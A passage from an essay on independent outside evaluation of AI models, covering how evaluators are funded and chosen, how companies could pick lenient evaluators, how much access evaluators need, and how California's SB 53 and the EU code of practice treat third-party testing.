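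METR's team spent about 1,100 hours at Anthropic, the equivalent of 27 working weeks, so the 13 hours needed to relabel 400 chatbot responses would add little. Specialists would take much longer to label long records of a coding agent's work, but a few hundred labels would still be feasible.

### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Donations let METR work without charging a fee, but there may not be enough of them. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a growing field. It proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first contributors together. Evaluators would then worry less about losing their income over one harsh report.

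A common fund makes the evaluator less dependent on any single company, but no less dependent on the companies as a group. If all of them want gentler tests, the power to cut the fund each year gives them a way to get those tests. It would help if someone other than the companies fixed their contributions several years in advance.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a broader proposal, for a body that would handle both accreditation and funding. The federation objects that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. This is slightly overstated, since METR has worked unpaid, although Anthropic did select METR.

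A company that chooses its evaluator can pick a lenient one, just as it could pick lenient psychiatrists. Suppose five careful organizations would find unsafe-response rates for the same model that average 7 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If their strictness follows a bell curve, the most lenient of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean:

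7 − 1.16 × 1.5 ≈ 5.3 percent

A company that knows the evaluators' reputations and picks the most lenient one can expect to publish 5.3 percent instead of 7 percent, without paying anyone to change a label. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this, but paying them from a common fund would not if companies could still choose among them. This is one reason the pollution regulator's experiment in Gujarat combined a central fund with randomly assigned auditors.

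Random assignment works only if the evaluators are competent and the company has to let them in. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, such as lawsuits and the loss of funding. It doesn't mention that a company can more easily retaliate by not inviting the evaluator back. A fund or clearinghouse could deal with this by assigning evaluators for several years at a time and requiring a company to explain publicly why it ended an assignment early.

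Commercial auditors have a stake in this work too. In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) criticized what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the White House accord. The article discloses that Desai's company sells the kind of accredited AI assurance under discussion. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but an auditing firm gains if the government requires accredited auditors, much as METR gains if companies must admit nonprofits.

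### Whether outsiders know enough

Developers can object, with some justification, that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge their models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar point in its title.

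An evaluator with too little access may miss a dangerous ability, or may think a model is dangerous because nobody has explained the safeguards around it. When METR worked inside Anthropic, it saw a private version of the company's risk report, which helped it judge whether the public version was right.

For most safety labels, though, the labeler needs only the conversation and the policy. An outsider can judge a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager as well as an employee can, and a clinician can probably judge it better. The objection is much stronger when the label concerns an AI agent working on the company's own software, because an outsider may need an engineer to explain what the agent did. An evaluator with employee-like access can ask for that explanation and then assign the label alone.

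An outside check can also give a company more credit than it deserves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A customer who reads that a respected nonprofit spent eleven weeks inside a company may assume that the nonprofit checked the safety scores, even if it was studying something else. The evaluator's report should therefore state which labels the evaluator assigned, which it rechecked and which it took from the company.

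### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. California's SB 53, whose whistleblower protections are described above, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire any, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

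The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe. A company that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator can also proceed without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty.

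Because of that second exception, it matters somewhat who counts as suitable. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The code also calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what this means in practice. A company could give evaluators much less access than METR had at Anthropic and still argue that it was appropriate.

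Both sets of rules concern who carries out an evaluation and deal mainly with extreme risks, but they set no standard for the people who label the data. A developer could report an outside evaluation under SB 53 even if its own staff had written the answer key the evaluator used. A test of whether a chatbot insults its users would probably fall outside both sets of rules.
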